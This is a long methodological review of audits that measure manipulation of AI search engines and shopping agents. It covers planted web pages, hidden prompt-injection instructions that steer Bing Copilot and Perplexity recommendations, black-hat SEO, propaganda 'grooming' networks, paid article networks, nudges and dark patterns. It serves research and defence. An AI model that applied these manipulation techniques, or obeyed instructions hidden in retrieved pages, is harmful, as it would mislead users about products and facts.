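A marker is strong evidence of where a claim came from. If an auditor invents an institute that no earlier page mentions, and an answer names it two days later, the answer almost certainly drew on the auditor's article or a copy. This holds even when the answer contains no citation.

For an invented subject, the marker rate also approximates the effect of the planted pages. Without those pages, the system would have no source for the claim, so the control rate should be zero.

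On contested topics, knowing the origin of a claim does not reveal whether it changed the conclusion. The figures below are for a hypothetical audit of the question about programmers:

| | Control: 100 answers | Treated: 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Contain the planted statistic | 0 | 10 |
| Conclude that AI will replace junior programmers | 40 | 42 |

The marker rate is 10%, but the planted article changed the conclusion in only about 2% of answers on balance. Most answers that repeated the statistic would have reached the same conclusion without it, and some may have quoted it only to disagree. The effect can also be larger than the marker rate. If the article's general argument raised the second figure from 40 to 55 but no answer repeated the statistic, the marker rate would be zero and the effect would be 15 points.

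In the Fudan study, three responses to the question about programmers contained a marker after a first citation, which shows that the planted material reached those answers. Liu and colleagues did not measure whether any answer became more pessimistic about programmers' jobs, and they say they did not test persuasion.

### Earlier tests with comparison pages

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) ran a live test with a control condition. They created 50 pages about fictitious products on their research group's own domain, then asked Bing Copilot and Perplexity to recommend a product. Some pages contained hidden instructions to the model, so the study mainly tested whether such instructions could manipulate the recommendations.

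Bing recommended a fictitious camera in 34.0% of runs without the instructions and 59.4% with them. It recommended the real cameras in the comparison 57.9% of the time in both conditions, which was possible because one answer could recommend several products. When only fictitious cameras were competing, Bing recommended both of two similar cameras every time without manipulation. With instructions added to one camera's page, Bing was 2.5 times as likely to recommend that camera as the other. The promoted camera was already at 100%, so its advantage came entirely from Bing recommending the other one less often, which an audit that recorded only the promoted camera's rate would have missed.

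The researchers also put instructions on one page to promote a different page. This worked at most 25% of the time on Bing, but in 80% of the successful cases the answer did not mention the page containing the instructions.

The main limitation of these experiments was that the new pages ranked too low to turn up for an ordinary question. The researchers therefore named their domain in each question, which few real users would do. Nestaas and colleagues defend this as a way to compare pages rigorously without polluting other people's search results. The method estimates a page's effect when the system has been told to find it, much like a replay audit but with the real product.

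In a smaller test, the researchers added an instruction to their group's page on the code-sharing site GitHub. The page already ranked among the top five results for the group's name. They then asked about the group without naming the page, and the instruction affected Bing Copilot, GPT-4o and Perplexity. An auditor can use this method without inventing anything, but only for subjects where the auditor's own pages already rank well. The researchers informed the companies in March 2024, and Microsoft changed Bing in response, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest.

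*Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study involving three of Liu's co-authors, tested pages that real manipulators had made. Search engine optimisation (SEO) means trying to make a page rank higher in search results, and black-hat SEO breaks the search engines' rules to do it. The researchers collected 1,000 pages that used black-hat SEO from Google's top 50 results for various searches, and ran the same searches three times on each of nine AI search systems.

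They calculated how many pages each stage stopped, on average, out of those that reached it. The systems did not search at all in 15.7% of cases. When they did search, the black-hat page was missing from the results 98.2% of the time, and when it was present, the final references left it out 85.2% of the time. Combining these gives the headline figure:

1 − (1 − 0.157) × (1 − 0.982) × (1 − 0.852) = 99.78%

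A later study, *Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026), cites the 98.2% figure, which covers only the search stage.

Chen, Hong and colleagues interpret the 99.78% total as resistance to manipulation, but they did not test ordinary pages for comparison. AI search systems cite only a few pages per answer, so an ordinary page ranked 40th on Google would probably be missing from most answers too. Many of the failures also had causes unrelated to resisting manipulation. ChatGPT did not search for 75.8% of the queries, and in 69.4% of those cases it had mistaken a string of keywords for a statement. When the researchers put the systems' rewritten queries into Google, 98.16% did not return the original page. Testing ordinary pages with the same Google rankings would have shown how much of the 99.78% was specific to black-hat pages.

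Their second experiment did include a comparison group. They built 450 websites for invented brands of the same type of product, in nine groups of 50. One group had plain pages, another used a traditional black-hat technique, and seven used methods aimed at AI search, such as anticipating the system's rewritten queries or changing the page layout. The researchers asked the questions ten times on each system and, as in the test by Nestaas and colleagues, restricted the search to their own domain.

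The reported figures are each group's share of all successes, not its success rate. On Perplexity, pages with shorter blocks of text made up 28.1% of the retrieved test pages and plain pages 7.3%. Because the nine groups' shares must add up to 100%, a method that did well reduced the plain pages' share. We therefore can't tell from these figures how often a plain page would have succeeded without the other 400 sites competing with it. Some shares also rest on very few cases. Perplexity's shares for final answers are all multiples of 12.5%, which suggests that only eight successes were divided among the nine groups.

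The versions of ChatGPT and Gemini in the experiment refused to open any of the test pages, so the results don't show how those models would have judged the pages if they had read them.

### The hot-dog champion and the paperweight company

In the best-known live test, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website in February 2026 that ranked technology journalists by their ability to eat hot dogs, with himself in first place, based on a championship that did not exist. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his report that Claude did not repeat it. Despite Schneier's title, the speed suggests that the systems retrieved the page rather than trained on it.

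Germain's site was not one of the large publishing platforms that the Fudan researchers favoured, and he says it gets little traffic. Yet his page succeeded where their 40 WordPress articles failed. His site may have had more standing with search engines, and he chose a question with no rival pages. One page on one topic is too little evidence to tell which of these mattered.

He also changed the treatment during the test. Some answers suggested that the article might be a joke, so he added a statement that it was not satire, and the systems then seemed to take the article more seriously for a while. The new sentence might have caused this, or the answers might just have varied as they ordinarily do. To find out, he would have needed a second page on a similar invented topic, without the added sentence.

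After the hoax was publicized, anyone who repeated the question was testing how AI search handles a famous prank. A reporter at Business Insider published a rival article naming herself as champion, but the system she tried to influence still named Germain. He thinks the main reason was that his own BBC report and several blog posts had repeated his claim, even though they said it was false. A commenter on Schneier's post quoted a Grok answer that described the whole hoax and the press coverage.

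*I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* (Makosiewicz, 2025) describes a longer test by the software company Ahrefs. Makosiewicz created a website for an invented maker of luxury paperweights and asked eight AI products 56 questions about the company. He then published three false accounts of the company that contradicted one another, added a page of official denials to its site, and asked the questions again. Gemini and Perplexity repeated planted information in 37% to 39% of their answers, while two ChatGPT models did so in less than 7%.

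Makosiewicz concluded that AI systems favor the most detailed story, even if it is false. Search Engine Journal's *Ahrefs Tested AI Misinformation, But Proved Something Else* objects that the company's site offered no rival story. The false accounts gave names, places and production figures, while the official page said that the company did not disclose such things. Of the 56 questions, 49 assumed something about the company, such as that its products had defects, and only the false accounts offered answers to them.

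Search Engine Journal also argues that none of the four sites was more official than the others, because the company had no history or outside recognition. That goes too far, since the company's site used its name as the web address and the ChatGPT models cited its official page in 84% of answers, so at least some systems could tell the sites apart. The objection about missing details is stronger, because Makosiewicz could not tell whether the systems preferred false claims or specific ones.

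He also added the denials and the false accounts at the same time. He could have separated their effects by using four similar invented companies: one with only the official page, one with only the false accounts, one with both, and one with neither. Including specific details on half of the official pages would also have tested the objection about missing answers.

Two of the scores are hard to interpret without a separate record of what each system retrieved. Claude never repeated a false claim, but it also never found the company's site, so its perfect score is not a good measure of how it judges evidence. Perplexity failed about 40% of the questions in the first round, partly because it confused the company, Xarumei, with the phone maker Xiaomi. Search Engine Journal considers it reasonable to read the name as a misspelling. Either way, the name was a poor choice for a test because many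 of the answers were about a different company.

### A protocol for a better live test

A stronger design would combine the Fudan study's markers and daily questions with a control group that runs at the same time. The auditor would invent many matched pairs of entities, such as two makers of desk lamps, and give each entity a plain, accurate website of the same age and quality. Before assigning treatment, the auditor would check that neither name appears elsewhere on the web and that no AI product mistakes either one for something else.

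The auditor would then register the plan by depositing a dated copy with an independent archive before publishing the test pages. The plan should specify the products, questions, main outcome, scoring rules and length of the test, and what happens if a provider withdraws a product partway through. The copy has to stay private until the test is over, because an AI search system might find a public plan that listed the invented names and report that the brands were fictitious. For the same reason, later auditors should not reuse the names that Liu and colleagues have published.

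Random assignment comes next. The table shows one way to divide 60 pairs, with hypothetical recommendation rates:

| Pairs | Twin chosen by coin toss | Other twin | Recommended: chosen twin | Recommended: other twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | No new page | No new page | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | Accurate new page | No new page | 22% | 10% |
| 20 | New page with false claims | Accurate new page | 34% | 20% |

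The 20 untouched pairs show the recommendation rate when no pages are added and whether that rate changes over time. In the second group, an accurate page adds 12 percentage points. In the third, false claims give the manipulated twin a lead of 14 points over its honest rival. The honest twin's rate is 2 points lower than that of the twin with an accurate page in the second group. The manipulated twin may have taken some recommendations from it, but the audit is too small to rule out chance.

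In the third group, the two new pages should go up at the same time on the same kind of site. If the auditor also wants to compare sites, the false page should appear on each kind of site equally often, to avoid the problem in the five travel pairs. Every page needs its own markers, including numbers that appear on no other page. Starting pairs on different dates would also prevent a single product update from coinciding with the start of every treatment.

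The auditor should include questions that name both twins, questions that name one, and general questions such as "Which desk lamp should I buy?", and report the results for each type separately. The general questions are closest to what a manipulator would want to influence and will probably show the smallest effects. A low rate on these questions is a useful result, because tests that name the invented subject cannot measure it.

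The auditor should start questioning the products before publication and continue every day for a period fixed in advance. Some products in the Fudan study took more than five days to cite anything, so one week is too short. Each rate should include all responses from the day of publication onward, even those from products that never found the page. After deleting the pages, the auditor should keep asking until the products stop citing them or repeating their content.

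Contested questions need a different kind of control, because researchers can't invent a matched counterpart to a real debate. They can instead collect many contested questions of similar difficulty, publish articles on a randomly chosen half, and score the system's conclusions on all of them. Each article should argue for a side chosen by coin toss, so that a general drift in the model's answers isn't mistaken for an effect of the articles. Markers in the articles would show which answers drew on them, and comparing the two halves would show whether the articles changed the system's conclusions.

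## Measuring manipulation that others have already published

An auditor can also study manipulation without publishing anything, because companies and governments already publish promotional material online, some of it written to influence AI answers. In an observational audit, the auditor finds an existing campaign, asks AI search products the questions it targets, and compares the promoted subjects with similar subjects that nobody has promoted. The campaigns are real, so the auditor doesn't have to guess how skilled or persistent a manipulator would be. The drawback is that the campaigners chose which subjects to promote, so the subjects weren't assigned at random.

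### Finding a network from two paid articles

The most detailed example comes from Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHUNTER*, who studied a Chinese service that publishes articles for paying clients. Each article looks ordinary, and the accounts do not reveal that they work together. The researchers therefore ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a commercial vendor. The Fudan researchers had bought placements to see whether they worked, but Tang and colleagues wanted to know which accounts would publish them. Starting from those accounts, they repeated four steps:

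1. Collect an account's past articles and have a language model pick out the names of likely clients from the titles.
2. Keep only names that are specific and rare in ordinary writing, because a search for a famous brand would turn up many unrelated authors.
3. Search three Chinese content platforms (Bilibili, Baijiahao and 360kuai) for those names, and record every account that used one in a title.
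4. Accept an account if it was recently active and met one of three conditions: it wrote about at least two clients, it shared titles with another account, or it posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

This produced 3,755 accounts. The researchers analysed 1,985 of them and inferred that 466,357 of the articles from those accounts were paid placements. The accounts had almost no human audience, with a median of nine followers on Bilibili. They also tended to post about the same client in the same weeks. For the median smaller client on Bilibili, 61.5% of an account's active weeks coincided with another account's posts about that client, compared with 29.4% expected by chance.

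Only the two ordered articles are known to be paid. The researchers classified the rest from title formats, a text classifier and each account's history, and a human annotator agreed with the labels on 89% of 153 articles. The check on accounts is less reassuring, because their rule accepted 60 of the 65 accounts that an annotator placed in the network but also five of the seven that the annotator considered ordinary. Its precision was 92%, but accepting all 72 accounts would have given 90%. Tang and colleagues describe their counts as lower bounds, since they estimate that they found only about 66% of the Bilibili accounts that such searches could reach. But the totals could also be too high if the rule lets in many ordinary accounts.

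### How often AI search cited the network

In October 2026, the researchers put ten questions to nine AI search products, five Chinese and four American, and collected 254 answers. Nine of the questions asked for recommendations in categories such as liver pills and road bikes, and the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve for those nine numbered 1,580. They traced these pages to the network at three levels of strictness:

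| Level | Pages that count | Share of cited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | A network account wrote the page | 4.5% |
| Extended | Also pages elsewhere with a network account's byline, or a title closely matching a network article for the same client | 7.2% |
| Broad | Also any page that names the client | 20% |

The strict level misses copies on other sites, and the broad level includes genuine reviews. The range from 4.5% to 20% therefore reflects uncertainty about who wrote the pages. It doesn't show the differences between products, which were large. Baidu's Wenxin accounts for about 60 of the roughly 70 pages at the strict level. Wenxin drew 27% of its citations from Baijiahao, which Baidu owns.

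ChatGPT cited no pages at the strict or extended level. However, the researchers tested it through an API, using the 2024 models GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so the consumer product might have behaved differently.

One campaign used a phrase that came close to serving as a marker. Network accounts published 1,185 articles naming a bicycle brand, and many of them ranked it first in a hierarchy of "one king and four queens". Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three runs. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the bicycle brand's title to commercial promotion. A phrase like this is weaker evidence than an auditor's own marker, because the auditor doesn't know where it originated. An article on a car website outside the mapped network shared a passage of 2,630 characters with a network article, and the researchers could not tell which article had copied the other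 or which was the source of Wenxin's claim.

### Why a category leader is a poor match

In a separate test, Tang and colleagues measured how often answers named the network's clients. They chose 14 clients with sustained campaigns, wrote one shopping question for each, and asked it three times on eight AI products. The control was a leading brand in the same category from outside the network. The answers named the client in 52% of cases and the control in 68%.

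The comparison is conservative because a leader has more customers, more independent reviews and a larger place in the model's training data. Answers would probably name it more often than the client if neither had a campaign, so the comparison is unlikely to exaggerate what the campaign achieved. For the same reason, it cannot measure the campaign's effect. The naming rates without a campaign below are hypothetical:

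| | Client without campaign | Client with campaign | Leader | Effect of campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure client | 5% | 52% | 68% | 47 points |
| Client already popular | 50% | 52% | 68% | 2 points |

The auditor observes only the two middle columns, which are identical in both rows. The naming rate therefore shows an association between being a client and appearing in answers. The clients had run campaigns for at least six of the previous twelve months, and firms that can afford this may also advertise in other ways. Some clients may have kept paying because AI search already named them.

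The study's other results give little evidence of a large effect that grows with spending. Clients that published more were not named more often, either among these 14 or in a separate test of 40. Answers named the client at least 79% of the time in five categories and at most 17% of the time in four. Even the gap between clients and leaders is uncertain because it rests on only 14 questions, and the researchers could not rule out that clients were named up to 7 points more often than leaders.

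In the first set of questions, the client appeared in 59% of answers that cited a page naming it and 15% of those that didn't. Like Tannenbaum's comparison of runs that did and did not cite a brand's website, this comparison doesn't show that the cited page caused the difference.

The first set also had a problem with its controls, because the researchers chose four of the nine after seeing the first answers. For each, they picked the brand outside the network that those answers named most often. They may have waited because some categories, such as quercetin supplements and Hong Kong residency agencies, have no obvious leader, but for road bikes they replaced a control they had already planned. Choosing controls this way favours them, since a brand picked for its high score usually owes some of that score to luck. Across all nine questions, answers named the client 43% of the time and the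 control about 64%. On the six questions that can be scored against a control planned in advance, the figures were 44% and 53%. This reduces the gap from about 21 points to 9, although leaving out three questions may explain some of the change. For the later test of 14 clients, the researchers fixed every control beforehand.

### Closer matches for a promoted brand

A similar brand without a campaign would be a better control than a leader. For each client, the auditor could choose several brands in the same category with similar prices, sales, age and independent coverage. The coverage has to date from before the campaign, because the campaign may itself have attracted attention. The auditor would need sales data and dated archives, and should choose the brands before seeing any answers.

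It is harder to establish that nobody is promoting the control brands. A brand absent from one network's articles may be paying another vendor, which would make the first network's campaign look less effective than it is. The network's articles also tend to rank several brands, with the client at the top, so a control brand might gain exposure from a lower place on the same list.

Comparing a brand with itself before its campaign removes most differences in reputation, but it requires answers collected before the campaign began. An auditor cannot recreate them later, because providers update their models and search indexes. The auditor can solve this by asking the same questions about many brands every week, storing the answers, and waiting for some of the brands to begin campaigns. The publication dates of the articles show when each campaign started. The auditor can then subtract the change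 in answers about a similar brand that has not started one, as in the before-and-after design described earlier.

Campaigns often begin when a company launches a product, which is also when genuine reviews appear. The form of campaigns also changes over time. Ranked lists fell from 50% of the main Bilibili accounts' placements in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, after a national broadcast had exposed such services and regulators had begun to act against them. An effect averaged over that period would mix different treatments. Pauses between campaigns do not restore the control condition, because the old articles stay online. If a platform removed a whole network on one day, the timing would have little to do with any single client's sales, and auditors could compare answers before and after. They would need to repeat their queries for some time after the removal, since some products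 in the Fudan study kept citing deleted articles.

In a replay audit, the auditor could also isolate the network's contribution by replacing the pages attributed to it with the next results in the ranking. This would not capture any influence the campaign had through training data or through unrecognised pages that copied its claims.

### Counting risky shops

Some audits of existing material have no control group. In September 2026, the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands. The questions included which websites were best for buying a brand and whether the brand shipped abroad, according to Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, reports that about 9% of the 6,795 answers contained a risky site. The rate was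 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini. Of the answers with a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without a warning and 9% advised against it. So about 5% of all answers (0.09 × 0.57) recommended a risky site.

This prevalence count estimates how often certain questions lead to bad addresses, but not how many of those addresses appeared because somebody manipulated the system. Podqi's definition of a risky site covered abandoned domains as well as impostors and sellers of suspected counterfeits, and the chatbots sometimes invented regional shops for brands that had none. Such errors can occur without any action by a third party. Running the same questions through an ordinary search engine would at least show whether AI search adds to the risk.

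Podqi also sells brand protection, so it has a commercial interest in a high figure. The count may still be right, but the company chose both the questions and the definition of risk. Questions about regional sites and international shipping produced risky addresses in 16% of answers, so including more of them would have raised the overall rate. That rate also fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second, both within September. An auditor who ran the two arms in different rounds could mistake a change that large for a difference between the arms.

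### Two audits of Russian propaganda

The choice of questions mattered even more in a dispute about "LLM grooming", the practice of flooding the web with false claims so that language models learn them in training or find them in searches. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on stories from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The chatbots repeated the false claims 33% of the time, according to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). The Decoder reported that NewsGuard used 15 false stories, and that the chatbots debunked them in 48% of answers and gave no clear verdict in 18%.

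In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much lower rate the following month. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from two cities, using four instances of each chatbot per city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

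Each question produced 32 answers, so their results can be broken down by type of question:

| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Cited a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Claims that major media had widely debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Obscure claims found in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (13%) |

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) would have found no Pravda citations if they had tested only the widely debunked claims. The citation rate also varied within each prompt type. In *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, they list no Pravda citations for NewsGuard's question about whether President Zelensky had banned the social network Truth Social. ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed that claim and another from NewsGuard as false in an informal retest that UTS (2025) published.

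NewsGuard's subjects alone do not explain its figure of 33%. Even if all 21 answers that supported a false claim had come from the five questions adapted from NewsGuard, the rate for those questions would have been only 13% (21 / 160). The wording probably mattered more. *Is Russia really 'grooming' Western AI?*, an Al Jazeera article by members of the Harvard study's team, says that NewsGuard designed two-thirds of its prompts to provoke falsehoods. Suppose a chatbot repeats a false claim in 2% of answers to neutral questions, 30% of answers to questions that assume the claim is true, and 64% of responses to requests for an article promoting it. An audit with equal numbers of each would correctly report 32%, and one with only neutral questions would correctly report 2%.

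NewsGuard also tested six more chatbots than Alyukov and colleagues did, and according to Techdirt's *Automated 'Pravda' Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously*, it did not publish results for individual models. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of mixing repeated claims with claims that the chatbots had flagged as disinformation. NewsGuard reported debunkings separately, but it did not release its full prompts and scoring rules, so the objection is hard to judge. An earlier NewsGuard audit, described in The Independent's *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns*, also found that about a third of answers repeated Russian narratives. Because both results come from the same company, the earlier one does not settle whether NewsGuard's prompts resemble what people ask.

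Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the citations came from "data voids", subjects on which little reliable information exists, and not from successful grooming. Their results suggest that Pravda rarely gets into answers where good coverage exists. But data voids and manipulation could both explain the citations, because a manipulator may succeed by publishing where nobody else has. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target data voids, though they doubt that Pravda does, because it mass-translates pro-Kremlin material on all kinds of subjects. The Fudan articles also did best where there was little competition, on an invented subject with few rival pages.

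Later audits have not repeated either study exactly, and their results again depend on the questions chosen. In July 2026, the think tank Demos tested AI models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one in six of 3,000 answers from five models supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about seven in ten answers.

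| Audit | Questions | Answers repeating or supporting the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, for NewsGuard | 15 false Pravda stories, with many prompts written to provoke falsehoods | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | A mixture of well-known and obscure claims | 5% |
| Demos, as reported by InternetUA | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | About 17% |
| GDI | Subjects chosen because they were data voids | 70% and 71% |

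The table does not show a trend over time, because the questions, models, claims and scoring rules all changed. An auditor would need to sample questions from real usage, including the many that no campaign targets, to estimate what ordinary users see. Tang and colleagues' rates don't estimate this either, because the team modelled its questions on the titles of the network's own articles.

None of the four propaganda audits used a matched control either. To test whether Pravda's publishing makes a difference, an auditor could pair each of its stories with a false claim of similar age, subject and obscurity that the network never published, and ask chatbots about both in the same words. If the chatbots accepted both kinds of claim equally often, the errors would probably reflect a general weakness on obscure subjects. If they accepted the Pravda stories more often, that would be evidence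 that the network had an effect, provided other outlets had not spread those stories more widely than the control claims.

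## Auditing agents that browse, buy and install

When an agent acts for its user, the auditor can record what it did, such as whether it added a warranty to the cart, instead of judging what an answer means. But the agent takes many steps before that action, and each step depends on the earlier ones. For example, if a shop puts an "editor's choice" badge on one desk lamp in the treated run, the agent may open that lamp's page there and another lamp's page in the control run. It then sees different reviews, prices and offers in each run, so the pair matches only up to the first click.

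The auditor can compare only how the runs end. If the auditor assigned the badge at random, the difference in outcomes is the effect of the badge and everything it led to, which is what a user would experience. To isolate the effect of a particular screen, the auditor can instead save the state of the task just before that screen, including the page, the cart, the cookies and the agent's record of its earlier steps, and start both runs from there.

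The choice can change which agent looks more vulnerable. In this hypothetical example, a shop adds an unrequested warranty at the checkout:

| | Reaches the checkout | Keeps the warranty, if it gets there | Keeps the warranty, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable agent | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| Clumsy agent | 30% | 60% | 18% |

The clumsy agent looks safer when judged by final outcomes, but only because it seldom reaches the checkout. It would look worse if both agents started from a saved checkout page. But starting from a saved page requires control over the website, because a real shop keeps carts and stock levels on its own servers, where the auditor cannot reset them.

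### Nudges in a prize game

Some researchers avoid diverging runs by reducing the task to one short decision. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, gave 14 models a game that psychologists had already run with people. The player chooses one of several baskets of prizes. The game hides the contents of each basket and deducts a few points for each entry the player reveals. The score is the value of the chosen basket minus these deductions. A nudge is a change in how the game presents the options, such as offering one basket as the default.

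The default was the basket with the most prizes, so accepting it was often sensible. People chose that basket in 51% of trials when the game offered no default and in 88% when it did, an effect of 37 percentage points. Most models also chose it about half the time without a default. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini chose it in every trial when it was the default, so the effect on them was close to 50 points.

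The game also suggested baskets at random. People took 35% of suggestions made before their first choice and 25% of those made after it. Many models took between 42% and 77% of the later suggestions, although o3 Mini took only 7%. In another condition, the game highlighted one row of prizes by making it cheaper to reveal. When a different row was more informative, people still started with the highlighted row 57% of the time, and several models did so more than 90% of the time. The discount gave both people and models some reason to start there, so comparing the two is more useful than looking at the models' rate alone.

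When a default was offered, people's average score rose from 161 to 175 points, and nearly all the models scored between 175 and 179. An auditor who recorded only scores would have concluded that the models decided as well as people did, and would have missed that some models accepted every default. A manipulator would offer a bad default, and this experiment did not systematically test bad defaults.

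Stronger models, including o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not differ significantly from people in how often they followed these nudges. Their resistance depended on how much they reasoned. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5 accepted 99% of defaults. In the default trials, the next setting cost nearly 30 times as much as the lowest, and the medium setting about 100 times as much. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that such an artificial game cannot show how large the effects would be in everyday use.

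### Randomised shopping

A mock shop is closer to everyday use but still keeps the decision to a single page. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed three models a grid of eight products and asked each to buy one for a typical person. For each of eight categories, from toothpaste to fitness watches, they created 500 versions of the page, randomly varying the products' positions, badges, prices, ratings and review counts.

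They then estimated how much each feature added to a product's appeal, U. In their model, the chance that the agent picks product j is

P(j) = exp(U_j) / Σ exp(U_k)

where the sum covers all eight products. If a product's chance is p and a change adds β to its appeal, the new chance is

p′ = p × exp(β) / (1 − p + p × exp(β))

The table shows the new chance that the agent picks a product it would otherwise pick 10% of the time. The figures for position and price follow from the published coefficients.

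| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the bottom row to the top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price lower by 10% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

A badge from the shop increased sales far more than a 10% discount did. The "Sponsored" label reduced sales slightly, but sponsored products usually get a better position as well. With Claude Sonnet 4, moving a sponsored product from the bottom row to the top would still raise its share of sales from 10% to about 25%.

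As with planted pages, the effect in percentage points depends on how likely the agent already was to choose the product. For Claude Sonnet 4, the badge would raise a 1% chance to 2.8%, a 10% chance to 24.3% and a 50% chance to 74.3%. Comparing agents by β avoids this dependence if the choice model is right.

Allouah and colleagues also ran a matched test of product descriptions. They recorded an agent's choices over 200 shuffles of the page, had a language model rewrite one product's description without inventing features, and repeated the same 200 shuffles. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three-quarters of the combinations of category and model showed no significant change, but one product gained 23.6 points. All the trials with the original descriptions ran first, so a model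 update in between could have biased the result. Updates can change an agent's choices substantially, as when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release and the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top.

Newer models have since replaced all three, but later experiments support the same conclusion. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) found similar susceptibility across several model families in agents that operate a computer through its screen. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, ran more than 80,000 shopping trials with 17 models. People's choices shifted by 4 points with the order of the products, 5 with ratings, 9.4 with price and 9.9 with nudges such as claims of popularity or scarcity. Agents' choices shifted in some cases by 90 points or more.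 That is the top of the agents' range, while the human figures are averages, so the typical gap between agents and people is smaller than the difference between these figures.

Here too, competing evidence reduced a cue's influence, as the agents gave less weight to price when products had different ratings. When the researchers made the ratings equal, price almost completely determined some models' choices. Testing a nudge on two otherwise identical products therefore probably shows close to the nudge's maximum effect.

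### Whole tasks on purpose-built websites

A shop can also manipulate an agent after the agent has chosen a product, by using dark patterns, which are interfaces that trick or pressure users into choices they didn't intend. The third party here is the site's owner.

For *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026), Ersoy, Lee and colleagues built four websites (a shop, a health portal, a streaming service and a news site) with 14 manipulative designs that they could switch on or off. They did not copy real websites because copies often lost functions such as search and login. Six agents carried out 88 combinations of task and design, three times each. Software logged every click and scored each run by fixed rules. For example, it counted an agent as falling for an automatically added warranty if the agent left the warranty in the cart and then clicked the checkout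 button.

On average, the agents fell for the design in 41% of runs. Designs that obstructed the task, such as pop-ups the agent had to deal with before continuing, worked best, at 52%. The more capable agents were generally more susceptible:

| Agent | Completed the task | Fell for the design, all runs | Fell for the design, completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skyvern | 56% | 72% | 72% |
| BrowserUse | 60% | 69% | 77% |
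| DoBrowser | 46% | 46% | 64% |
| VisualWebArena | 19% | 31% | 31% |
| WebArena | 23% | 15% | 22% |
| Agent-E | 30% | 12% | 28% |

The last column, calculated from the published shares of each outcome, helps show how much of this the clumsy-agent problem explains. Ersoy and colleagues watched 50 recordings of the three weaker agents failing a task without falling for the design. Some agents got stuck in loops, and others failed before they reached the design. Counting only completed runs raises Agent-E's rate from 12% to 28%, but leaves a wide gap between the weaker agents and the others. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the weaker agents may have completed only the easier tasks. Starting every agent from the same saved page would be a better test.

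The designs also interfered with the tasks. BrowserUse completed 76% of tasks on the plain sites and about 60% with one design present. The plain runs covered 32 tasks, while the other runs covered 88 combinations of task and design, so a different mix of tasks could explain part of the drop. An auditor can avoid this by giving each task the same weight in both sets of runs.

The 41% success rate does not measure how much the manipulation changed the agents' choices. Measuring that would require a neutral version of each choice, such as a warranty offered in an unticked box, because some agents might buy the warranty anyway.

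### Real websites altered in the auditor's browser

Purpose-built websites are easy to control, but they lack the clutter of a real shop. Publishing a manipulative shop on the open web could deceive real customers. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by using a browser extension that changes a page after the real website has sent it, so only the agent in that browser sees the change. The shop's search, stock and checkout still work as usual. ABxLab, the software behind Cherep and colleagues' shopping trials, similarly intercepts and changes pages on their way to the agent.

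SusBench has 313 tasks on 55 consumer websites and 123 inserted designs of nine types. The researchers tested five agents and 29 people, and 25 of the people believed that the designs came from the websites. People avoided the designs in 67.5% of cases and the agents in 62% to 68%, with no detectable overall difference. The rates for some types varied widely:

| Share of cases in which the design failed | People | Three agents that also read the page's code | Two agents that saw only screenshots |
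|---|---|---|---|
| Option selected in advance | 44% | 13–37% | 19–24% |
| Pop-up advertisement | 86% | 93–100% | 66% |
| Advertisement disguised as a button | 60% | 45–69% | 84% |
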